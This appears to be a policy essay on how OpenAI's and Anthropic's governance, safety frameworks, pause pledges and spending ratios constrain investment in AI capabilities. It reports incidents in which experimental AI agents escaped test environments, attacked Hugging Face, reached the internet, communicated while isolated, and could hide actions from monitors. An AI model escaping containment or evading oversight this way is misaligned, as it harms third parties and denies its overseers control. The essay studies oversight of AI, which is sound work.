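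There are also good arguments against treating investment in capabilities as a safety decision. The committee oversees "processes and practices", a phrase that doesn't naturally describe a budget. Its approval right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, so if it used to review only finished models, it might have no right to approve new training runs. The memorandum separately lists major actions that need the nonprofit's written approval, such as a sale of the company's material assets, and buying computing power isn't on the list. The attorneys general also accepted that the company would balance profit against the mission in some decisions. Models are OpenAI's main product, so if every decision to train one were a safety issue, the company could weigh profit in few of its important decisions.

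How the board classifies the run changes the answer in the hypothetical case. If the board treats it as an ordinary business decision, the directors count the $4 billion of expected profit, and the outcome depends on how much weight they give to harm, with the same forty-cent threshold as under the ordinary PBC rule.

If the whole decision is a safety issue, the directors ignore the $4 billion, as well as the $2 billion that the safeguards would cost the stockholders. They compare only the model's benefits to people with the harm it might do them. They would want the safeguards, which prevent $5 billion of expected harm, unless the delay cost the public more than that. They would then train the model only if they expected it to bring outsiders more than $5 billion of benefit.

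A board could also treat whether to train a model as a business decision and which safeguards to use as a safety decision. It could then consider profit when deciding whether to train the model, but not when choosing the safeguards.

| How the board classifies the decision | Does profit count? | Best choice in the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary business decision | Yes | Train without the safeguards if a dollar of harm counts for less than forty cents; otherwise do not train |
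| Safety issue | No | Train with the safeguards if outsiders gain more than $5 billion from the model; otherwise do not train |
| Business decision to train, safety decision on the safeguards | Only on whether to train | Train with the safeguards if a dollar of harm counts for less than forty cents; otherwise do not train |

As in the earlier calculation, the rows that count profit exclude any benefit the model has for outsiders, and no row accounts for the rival.

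The mission-only rule also makes a director's decision about safeguards depend less on her estimate of the danger. A director who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would not pay for the safeguards as a business matter, but she should still do so as a safety matter, because the cost falls on the stockholders and the rule bars her from considering it.

Taken literally, the rule would never let a board reject a useful safeguard because it cost stockholders too much. That seems too strict to be workable, and directors can get around it by arguing that OpenAI needs revenue to stay at the frontier and has to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out. This argument has some support in the Charter, which includes technical leadership among its principles. It would let directors consider revenue as a means to the mission rather than as a benefit to stockholders.

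Skipping the safeguards gains the invented company $2 billion and adds $5 billion of expected harm, so each extra dollar would still have to produce more than $2.50 of public benefit to justify the decision. A board might believe it would, but the board would have to argue from the benefit to the public, and a record containing only arguments about revenue would look bad. How strict the rule is in practice therefore depends a lot on whether anyone outside the boardroom reads that record.

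OpenAI's own statements support treating at least some training decisions as safety decisions. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company published an essay on 30 November saying it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Its example was a pause in September in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If pausing training is a safety decision, it is hard to see why resuming it would be a purely commercial one. But a company essay doesn't settle what a certificate means, and OpenAI may have been using "safety decisions" loosely.

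The split version is probably closest to what the agreements mean. The safeguards around a training run are clearly a safety issue, and so is the decision to start a particular run when the staff put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. But if the board signs a ten-year contract for computing power before anyone has designed the models that will use it, there is no model to assess and no estimate of harm, so the directors could reasonably treat the contract as a business decision. The mission-only rule would then apply to individual runs, while the activity level, meaning how much training the company does overall, would be left to the ordinary balance. Each such contract would also make it more expensive to turn down later runs, because the company would already have committed the money.

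A rule triggered by known danger also gives a company some reason not to look for danger. If nobody estimates the chance of disaster, a training run looks more like an ordinary purchase. The *Caremark* duty to monitor the company reduces this problem a little, and the SSC could reduce it much more by requiring an estimate before large runs.

### How the committee has used its powers

The best public evidence is the testimony of Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes it in a September review of OpenAI's compliance with the agreements. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its questions or requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback.

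This is evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. However, it came from the committee's chair, and the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The examples are of reviews before release, when the company has already paid for most of the training. A delayed release costs revenue, but it doesn't stop a company from spending the next $10 billion on a larger training run.

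Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources for more. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the review found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and had no chief executive in September. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may not reveal how he sees the committee, but it fits badly with the nonprofit being supposed to check the PBC's safety decisions.

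The nonprofit could fix the staffing problem fairly easily. Under the California memorandum, the PBC must provide, free of charge, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A lack of staff would therefore be hard to blame on the company's budget, but it could persist if the nonprofit's directors are reluctant to make demands on a company they also direct.

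At the time of the review, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. This overlap matters a great deal when someone has to decide whether an issue is about safety, because the same people benefit if the answer is no. Once an issue is treated as a safety issue, the overlap ought not to matter, since both boards should then consider only the mission. The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, but training can only remind them of the conflict.

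*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI agreed with Cerebras, a chip company, about two months after signing the memorandum. It says trial documents showed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and Adam D'Angelo, a director, all held shares in Cerebras. D'Angelo was also one of the SSC's four members when 80,000 Hours described the committee in November 2025. The shareholdings don't show that anyone acted improperly, but a committee member with a stake in a chip supplier has a conflict of interest when judging whether OpenAI should buy fewer chips.

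The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and it met this deadline about six weeks early. On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method based on human judgments while at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the SSC and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). The report card calls this the bare minimum, since nine of eleven directors still sit on both boards.

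That criticism focuses on the number of seats and underrates the importance of who fills them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that faster AI progress could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A committee member with those views and the expertise to question the staff could make the mission-only rule considerably more demanding. But he is only one member, and he asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

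### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the models to the public, so the power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack. This makes the committee's authority over development much more important than it seemed in 2025.

The record leaves some doubt about who made which decision. According to Not For Private Gain's review, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later. It did not learn that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face until about a week after the attack. The review could not establish whether anyone told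 the SSC about the earlier warnings.

Choosing whether to continue those tests was a safety decision. But the mission-only rule applies to the PBC's board and the members of the SSC, while employees made the choices in June and July. An engineer who keeps a test running to meet a deadline may never think about stockholders, and the directors may never hear of it. The rule affects that engineer's choice only if the directors and the committee turn it into procedures, for example by requiring staff to stop a test after an escape and report the escape to the committee within a day.

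Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of the attack. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger rating. A board could consider only humanity's interests and still oversee its laboratories badly, so a serious accident doesn't show that the directors put money first. The decision to resume testing after a warning is more suggestive, but an outsider would need to see what the decision-makers discussed before concluding that profit influenced them.

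California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, drew the harsher conclusion and sued both the PBC and the nonprofit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators full details. It also repeats, almost word for word, the warning about a loss of control in Christiano's statement. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

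OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and significantly more investment in catching misbehaviour by its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A spokesperson said in response to the suit that every major lab had identified the same challenge and that OpenAI had published both its own technical report and an independent one, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The company also said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack.

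OpenAI's handling of Astra, its next major model, gives some support to this account. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and evaluation in August while it tightened security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities in OpenAI's safety framework, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was working out those safeguards as it went, because it had not updated the framework to specify them. The pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt capability work for safety reasons. It is less clear that the mission-only rule or the SSC had much to do with them, since so little is public about how the committee uses its authority.

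OpenAI has since agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The evaluators are separate from the SSC and have the right to publish their findings, but they have no vote on whether a run goes ahead. Their reports could still help the committee, which has no research staff of its own.

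The PBC's first annual report on its mission was due around late October 2026, although the memorandum sets no exact date. News coverage through the end of November gives no sign that OpenAI has published it. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to use the report to define "safety and security" decisions, publish the contract wording and disclose when the committee had delayed or stopped a model. The report would settle much of the argument over scope if it stated whether the committee must approve large training runs before they start.

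## Promises to stop or wait

Directors who consider only the mission can still disagree about whether a training run is too dangerous. A company could settle some of these disputes in advance by naming an event and promising to stop or wait when it happens. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made such promises, but they have kept most of the power to decide whether the event has happened and to rewrite the promise.

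### The stop-and-assist clause

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". The terms would be worked out case by case, but OpenAI's example of a trigger was a project that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

If the invented company had made the same promise and its rival seemed to qualify for help, the board would have to interpret nearly every word of the promise.

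The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned", which presumably means that a project shares OpenAI's goal of making AGI benefit everyone. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because its stated purpose is close to that goal. But the two companies have taken different positions on military work. Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for the military, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). A board that wanted to avoid the clause could cite this kind of disagreement, and the Charter doesn't specify how much disagreement is too much.

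In OpenAI's promise to stop, "safety-conscious" could refer to a project's intentions or its record. A published safety policy might be enough to show good intentions, but a clean record is harder to find, since Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A strict test would weaken the promise, because fewer rivals would qualify and OpenAI would have to stop less often.

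The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" could mean that the rival must be ahead of OpenAI, or only that the rival must be close while OpenAI hasn't yet built AGI. The difference matters a lot now. According to Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman said in a recent interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If both are right, at least one rival probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. If the clause covers any close rival, OpenAI should already be asking whether that rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, but if it covers only a rival that is ahead, OpenAI can carry on because it expects to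 build AGI first.

I think most readers would take the clause to cover only a rival that is ahead, because it would be strange for a leading company to promise to drop out and help the runner-up. However, the Charter's stated concern is a late-stage race that leaves no time for safety precautions. This supports the broader meaning, since such a race is probably worst when the competitors are level.

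The two-year trigger also leaves much undecided. OpenAI offered it as an example, so the board could choose a different one. Applying it also means estimating another company's chance of success without seeing that company's unreleased models. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and well-informed people disagree widely about how close anyone is to that. The Charter doesn't say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it, so by default OpenAI's own directors would decide whether OpenAI has to stop.

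### What stopping would do to the budget

"Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI stops training frontier models (the most capable ones), or that it stops selling AI products. In an earlier essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described the clause as helping other organisations advance safety "instead of racing with them in late-stage AGI development". On that description, OpenAI could probably keep its existing products and give up only the race to build the next models.

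Assisting a rival might cost as much as competing with it. In the hypothetical case, the company would cancel its run, lose the $4 billion profit it expected, and might then lend the rival its chips and engineers. It would still owe whatever it had agreed to pay for computing power. Its own investment in capabilities would fall while the rival's rose, perhaps by the same amount.

That could still make the world safer, because a leading company with no close rival has more time for precautions. But the clause would reduce the number of competing companies without necessarily reducing their total spending. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since regulators usually try to prevent agreements in which one company promises to stop competing with another.

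### Whether the promise still stands

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of principles for OpenAI in April and did not repeat the stop-and-assist clause. Five months later, Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website with the clause in it. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require it to keep publishing the Charter, and an essay by the chief executive can't release it from them. Desmarais therefore goes too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project.

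The omission is still a bad sign. Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards the promise, and asked the company whether it remains committed and what it has done to prepare. Preparing would at least mean assigning someone to track how close other projects are to AGI.

Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This improves on the Charter in one way, because the trigger is an unsolved danger rather than a rival's lead, so it could stop a company that is ahead. But Altman stated an expectation rather than a commitment, and he didn't say who would judge whether the problems had been solved.

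### The need to be at the cutting edge

The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to invest in capabilities. It states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society effectively, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

The cost of staying at the cutting edge depends on what rivals spend. If a rival doubles its training budget, OpenAI has a reason to double its own, and a rival that also aims to stay at the cutting edge would then have a reason to spend more again. A board could use this aim to justify almost any budget if another company was spending a similar amount.

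The OpenAI Charter's aim of being at the cutting edge of AI is compatible with its stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI could try to lead until a suitable project came close to building AGI, then stop competing and assist it. The Charter also treats leadership as a means, since OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. A director who cited the aim of leading as a reason to ignore the clause would be putting the means ahead of the goal.

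In practice, though, the Charter's cutting-edge principle makes the clause much less likely to apply. If the clause covers only a rival that is ahead, OpenAI can avoid it by spending enough to stay in front. On that reading, a board that sincerely followed both principles would invest heavily in capabilities while OpenAI led, and the Charter would require it to stop only after a rival had pulled ahead.

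Altman gives another justification in his 2026 principles. He acknowledges that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and explains it by OpenAI's belief in universal prosperity. Giving billions of people access to AI does take a lot of computing power, but his explanation applies equally to chips that serve users and chips that train stronger models.

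### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's published statements were narrower than the promise some people remember it making, which was not to advance the frontier. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had also trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. By the time of the public release, the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. These statements concern what Anthropic published and released. In the same essay, the company argued that good safety research requires access to frontier models, which is a reason to train them.

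The evidence for the broader promise is people's memories of private conversations. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it claimed that the largest version beat its rivals on common tests. Several people in the AI safety field then said they had understood from Anthropic's leaders that the company would not push the frontier forward. I give these memories some weight, because people may have chosen to fund or join the company partly on that understanding. But they don't establish what Anthropic agreed to. For example, a promise not to release the strongest model first would still allow the company to train it.

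TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic's fundraising documents described a plan to spend about $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the time. That plan is hard to reconcile with a promise to stay behind the frontier, at least in training.

Amodei now holds that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. This promise is also conditional, but it depends on a change in the company's own beliefs rather than on any particular test result or accident.

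In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can change the odds, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it. In the terms of accident law, he is emphasising care over activity level. If enough care can make the danger very small, a limit on total spending matters less. Care can't reduce the danger that far in the invented case, because the safeguards only halve the risk.

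### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Safety frameworks are meant to require care before a model becomes dangerous. A company sets a threshold for an ability it is worried about, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests its models during development. If a model crosses the threshold before the required safeguards are ready, the company has to delay the release or, for some thresholds, stop training.

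If such a framework required the $2 billion safeguards, the invented company's board could not skip them without breaking its policy or rewriting it.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, with stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic also pledged to pause training more powerful models if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Because this pledge covered training and not just release, it could have limited capability investment directly.

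The pledge always allowed exceptions. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. The company reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger.

Anthropic's policy made the company spend money on safety, but it did not stop the release of Claude Opus 4. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of protections to the model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with dangerous weapons.

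Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped the pause pledge. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

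It is hard to know whether one company's restraint would help, and Anthropic's answer may be right. But the change removes the pledge when a rival is close behind, which is when it would have mattered most, because a company in that position gives up far more by pausing than one with a large lead. If US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, Anthropic may never have the lead it would need for the pledge to apply. Mowshowitz's description of the new version as a plan of action and not a set of commitments seems fair on this point.

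Anthropic could withdraw its pledge without asking anyone outside the company. The pledge lasted about two and a half years, and I know of no training run that Anthropic publicly stopped because of it. Withdrawing it was probably more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it when it applied. Still, people who relied on the pledge between 2023 and 2026 had less protection than they thought.

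### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The current version has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Not For Private Gain says the framework calls for OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches Critical in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. Like Anthropic's 2024 policy, the framework has an exception based on what rivals do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

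In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the new one a "watered-down version" of the old. The new framework omits the requirement to stop development at Critical. The older framework has outside experts test models and safeguards, while under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also applies mostly to models available outside the company, and it doesn't have OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are adequate.

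The Preparedness Framework remains in effect, so OpenAI has not withdrawn these commitments. But the law attaches penalties to the narrower document.

### When a framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each violation, including a failure to follow the framework, can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't set a threshold at which training must stop, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

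New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly mostly requires companies to explain their own approach to risk and report serious incidents. The state legislature had first passed a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban, which the final version dropped, would have given New York a say in how much risk was too much.

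The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, under which developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The code comes closer than either state law to setting a condition on capability investment, because companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the regulator's supervision. The invented company could set its limit at a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe, and a run with a 1 in 1,000 chance would then pass unless the regulator objected to the limit.

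These rules all give companies a reason to promise less. If the law punishes developers for missing their own standards, a developer with a demanding standard takes on more legal risk than one with a vague one. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to put only what the law requires in its official framework and to publish anything more ambitious elsewhere.

A company that wants its board to stay free to change its mind about a halt probably has a better reason to publish a narrower framework than avoiding the fine. If the official framework required a halt at a given threshold, a board that knowingly trained past it would be choosing to violate SB 53 and would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. The board would have much more freedom if only a voluntary document required the halt. The $1 million fine is too small to explain the narrower framework, since it is one two-thousandth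 of the cost of the safeguards in the hypothetical case.

OpenAI had already encountered the risk in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that the company had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, and published the narrower framework about three months later. The timing doesn't prove that the complaint was the reason, and OpenAI would have needed a document suited to the new rules anyway. Keeping two frameworks also has an advantage for the public, because a company with only one might have weakened the whole framework.

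### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's response to its Astra model in August 2026 is the clearest test so far of a threshold meant to stop development. On 7 August, the company said Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By 18 August, it required its strictest security for any work involving the model. Some training and testing already met that standard and continued, but much of the rest stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. The company restarted its largest run ten days later.

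The Preparedness Framework seems to have contributed to this pause, since OpenAI tied its new security requirements to the Critical level. But the framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model, and OpenAI instead let some of the work continue under safeguards it had not yet written into the framework. That may well have been sensible, but the framework was meant to settle such choices beforehand.

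The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models because a research model had exploited a mistake in the configuration and got some access to the internet. The company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

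OpenAI used the time to test its defences. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it moved training and evaluation into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet, and they found ways to communicate with each other when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that a model could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly low standard, because the worry is about models that are good at non-trivial exploits.

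OpenAI appears to have decided on its own to resume training. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let models hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

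I don't think the Preparedness Framework clearly required the September pause. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas an escape through a configuration error is a security failure. The public record also doesn't show whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered either pause. Managers seem to have chosen the September pause after a frightening incident, which is to their credit, but they could also have chosen to continue.

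### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic also held back some of its riskier training in August, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In a larger announcement on 30 November, Amodei said the company would postpone pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on security and on making the model behave as intended. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and he didn't present it as a requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

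He called six weeks substantial because the leading companies are so close together. The delay is less significant compared with Anthropic's own rate of progress. METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that rate, Anthropic would make roughly as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in 12 weeks the year before. Even with the delay, the company may advance further over the year than it did in the previous one.

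Delaying the training of its new model does not necessarily change how much Anthropic spends. The company still has long-term commitments to buy computing power, and it can use the chips for other work while it waits. It did move more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. If those employees had been working on capabilities, this was a real but modest shift in investment.

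Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so stockholders don't seem to have minded. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But the rise counts against the idea that announcing a delay always alarms a newly listed company's investors.

Both companies have also made promises about AI systems that improve themselves. In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". These statements could one day lead to a real limit, but before OpenAI could apply them, it would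 have to decide what counts as safe and how to compare a superintelligence with people.

Anthropic's promise is more specific. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun waiting 14 days. That is at most a quarter of the wait he thinks the law should require. Someone still has to decide which models are significantly more capable, but an outside evaluator could then check whether Anthropic had waited by comparing two dates. It would be harder to check whether a rival was "value-aligned" or close to AGI. Anthropic remains free to shorten the wait or abandon it, and Amodei says that voluntary action by individual companies will not be enough.

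## Ceilings and ratios on spending

A spending limit stated as a number, such as a maximum training budget or a minimum share of computing power for safety, would be almost as easy to check as Anthropic's 14-day wait. No leading lab appears to have capped its own investment in capabilities. OpenAI once promised a ratio but never published figures that would show whether it kept the promise.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

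In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20%. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public remark fits their account.

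That August, Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". This target was much easier to meet than one limited to research on controlling superintelligence, because safety work across a whole company can include content filters and routine testing before a release.

A second weakness of the original wording was that it promised a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the project 20 units over four years. Providing those 20 units would fulfill the promise even if OpenAI's total later grew to 1,000 units and the project's share was only 2% of it.

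In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They based the one-third minimum on a judgment about priorities, not on an estimate of how much safety research the danger requires.

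### What the labs disclose

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026, which is the best recent disclosure. This is far below both 20% and a third, though Anthropic counts safety work conservatively. Press accounts differ on what the 12% figure published with it means. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interprets it as the share of research computing used by AI-driven research, not the safety share within that research. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if the labs coordinate on slowing down, and it wants the outside evaluators it plans to embed in the company to monitor those numbers.

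Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If the July week was typical and both sources mean roughly the same thing by research, safety received about $360 million in those six months. A third of the $5.93 billion would have been about $2 billion. Both assumptions are uncertain because Anthropic runs its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how the pool is divided.

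Even fewer figures are available for staff. Anthropic transferred more than 100 employees to alignment, security and related work, but that number does not show what share of its staff works in those areas. OpenAI appears to have published no current figure for either staff or computing power.

### How to meet a ratio without slowing down

Suppose the invented company spends $10 billion a year on AI research ($0.6 billion on safety and $9.4 billion on capabilities), and its board adopts the one-third target.

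The cheapest way to comply is to relabel about $2.7 billion of existing work as safety spending. The company could, for example, reclassify its whole budget for training models on human judgments, while its researchers ran the same experiments as before.

The company could also comply honestly by increasing its total spending. If it raised safety spending to $4.7 billion and left capabilities at $9.4 billion, safety would be a third of the new total. The following year it could double both amounts, bringing capability spending to $18.8 billion, and still meet the target. This would fund far more safety research, which might be very valuable, but the ratio would not have slowed capability investment.

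A ratio slows capabilities if total spending can't grow. With a fixed budget of $10 billion, giving a third to safety would cut capability investment by nearly 30%. Labs are partly in this position in the short run. Anthropic says it is short of computing power and, according to Tom's Hardware, links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A strict ratio imposed tomorrow would therefore take chips from other uses for perhaps a year, until new ones arrived. The company might take them from customers instead of capability research, but it would lose revenue.

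The ratio would also limit capability spending if the company ran out of useful safety research to fund. Capability work would then have to wait for more safety researchers and ideas. A company in a hurry would be tempted to fill the quota with expensive, unnecessary experiments instead.

A ceiling on capabilities spending avoids the problem of growth but not the problem of relabelling. A ceiling in dollars also loosens over time, because each dollar buys more. Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. That figure is for running models, but training gets more efficient too. Somebody would have to keep lowering the ceiling to hold back progress by the same amount.

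### What bank capital requirements do

Bank regulators set a limit on risk that grows with the company. A bank must fund part of its lending with money from shareholders and past profits, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the international standard, this money must equal at least 8% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, plus buffers.

A bank with $8 billion of its own funds can make $100 billion of ordinary business loans if these carry a risk weight of 100%. If home mortgages carry a risk weight of 50%, it can make $200 billion of those instead. To lend businesses another $10 billion, the bank must add $800 million of its own funds or reduce its other risky assets.

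If the $100 billion of business loans lose 5% of their value, the owners lose $5 billion and the depositors lose nothing. If the owners had put in only $1 billion, depositors or their insurer would lose the other $4 billion, even though the owners would have kept all the profit in a good year. The requirement makes the owners bear more of the risk they choose.

The hypothetical company's shareholders have the same incentive to gamble, because most of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster would fall on other people. If a supervisor required the company to hold $10 of its own funds for each dollar of expected harm, the training run would require $100 billion in reserve without the safeguards and $50 billion with them. If holding reserves costs the company 5% a year, the safeguards would save it $2.5 billion in the first year. That is more than the $2 billion they cost, so a board that cared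 only about its shareholders would then buy them.

This limit improves considerably on a safety ratio because it depends on how dangerous the particular run is. It has two weaknesses, even in theory. A bank's own funds can cover most of what it is likely to lose, but no AI company could cover the worst case. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit on 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which would cover less than 2% of a $10 trillion loss. The limit also rises whenever investors are enthusiastic. Another $100 billion from shareholders, roughly the size of Anthropic's November share sale, would allow the invented company a second run without safeguards.

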